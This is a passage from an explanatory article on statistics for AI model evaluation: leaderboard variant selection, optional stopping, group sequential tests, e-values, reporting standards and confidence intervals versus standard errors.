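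The size of the benefit from testing many variants was also in dispute. The paper gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, points out that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

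Messing estimated the average benefit of picking the best of 27 variants from 4,676 real matches, then projected it to the number of votes that a model typically had at launch:

| How matches are scored | Benefit with about 163 votes per model | Benefit with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 points | 10 points |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 points | 7 points |

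On this scale, a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of matches. Messing's 10 points for human votes agrees well with LMArena's 11, since both imply that chance moves a rating by about 5 points at that number of votes. The benefit comes from sampling, so it shrinks as votes accumulate. With one LLM judge, most of the benefit remains, because more matches do not average out that judge's preferences.

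These figures assume that the variants are equally good. In practice some are better, and LMArena reasonably argues that helping developers find them is useful. The published score should then come from data not used to choose the variant. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still allows private testing of several variants but labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. If the rating pools old and new votes, the bias shrinks but does not disappear. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which every submitted variant's score is published permanently.

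Fresh data do not help if the developer selected a favourable judge and keeps using it. They also cannot separate nearly equal models. In simulations, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correcting the winner's score reduced its inflation but left near-tied models hard to rank.

Developers can also select results by using a different variant for each benchmark, which can produce a set of scores that no single model could achieve. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

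### Testing until the result is significant

An evaluator can also mislead with a single comparison, by checking the p-value after each batch and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the two systems are equally good and the data come in ten batches of equal size, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. It also exaggerates the measured gap between the systems, because the evaluator stops when chance has made the gap look large.

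*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group sequential tests, which clinical trials have long used. With ten planned checks, Pocock's version raises the threshold for t from 1.96 to about 2.56 at every check, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. The evaluator has to fix the maximum number of checks in advance. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once a model's margin of error reached 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) points out that savings are smaller for close comparisons, which may need almost the whole benchmark.

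Many evaluations stop for unplanned reasons, such as running out of money, and an e-value remains valid when they do. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. The gambler starts with one unit, and if the two systems are equally good, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level as soon as the winnings reach 1/0.05 = 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) uses this rule to test how models read financial charts.

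In the running example, suppose the gambler decides beforehand to stake 20% of the current total on the new system at every disagreement. The total grows by a factor of 1.2 with each of the 100 wins and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 with each of the 60 losses:

1.2¹⁰⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 127

The e-value of 127 is well above 20, so the result is significant no matter when or why the evaluator stopped. The evidence is weaker than in the ordinary test, though, because an e-value of 127 corresponds to a p-value of at most 1/127, or 0.008, while the ordinary test gives 0.0015.

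Repeating the test as results come in cannot explain a very large t either. If two equally good systems answered a million items and someone ran the test after every item from the thousandth onwards, the chance that t would ever exceed 5 would be less than one in 10,000.

### What a report has to contain

Readers can check for these problems only if the evaluators publish enough detail:

| What to report | In the running example | What a reader can do with it |
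|---|---|---|
| Both systems' scores on every item | 1,000 pairs of scores | Repeat the test or run a different one |
| Number of items and clusters | 1,000 independent items | Check whether the effective sample is smaller |
| Raw difference with its 95% interval | 4 points (1.5 to 6.5) | Compare it with the smallest difference that matters |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.66 | Calculate the paired standard error from the averages |
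| Every comparison run | The number of systems, prompts, judges and metrics tried | Correct for multiple tests and look for selection |
| Settings fixed in advance | Prompt, judge, harness, main metric and stopping rule | See which choices came after the results |

Item-level scores are the most useful results to report, because readers can use them to calculate the difference, interval and correlation, and to find faulty items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend looking for items on which models that do well on the rest of the benchmark do no better than other models, since these items may have a wrong answer key. Their public repository, OpenEval, collects item-level results. Owners of a private benchmark can still publish scores by item number, since a paired test does not require the questions. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format for recording who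 ran an evaluation, the settings, the metrics and, where available, the individual outputs.

Evaluators who fix their settings in advance may still tune them later. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, allows for the possibility that evaluators may need to refine prompts or scoring rules. Under the guide, evaluators should state their objectives first, then record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then see how many versions were tried before the published one.

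### Error bars and software

In a draft guide, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The two are easy to confuse on a chart. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist who writes for statsforevals, warns in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies often draw bars one standard error either way, frequently without a label. Such bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain.

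In the running example, bars of one standard error run from 64.5% to 67.5% for the new system and from 60.5% to 63.5% for the baseline. Because the bars do not overlap, the lead looks certain. A single bar for the paired difference would avoid this problem. For independent samples with equal standard errors, bars of one standard error that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.16, while 95% intervals that just touch correspond to about 0.006.

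Free software now does most of these calculations. From a table of item-level scores, *evalci* produces paired tests, intervals that account for clusters, and Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections across every pair of systems. It also estimates how many items a comparison needs. Arawjo maintains a similar package, evalstats. In R, lme4 fits the mixed models that Mandujano Reyes describes, and gsDesign calculates thresholds for group sequential tests. None of these programs can correct for a prompt, judge or model variant that the evaluator tried and left out of the data.
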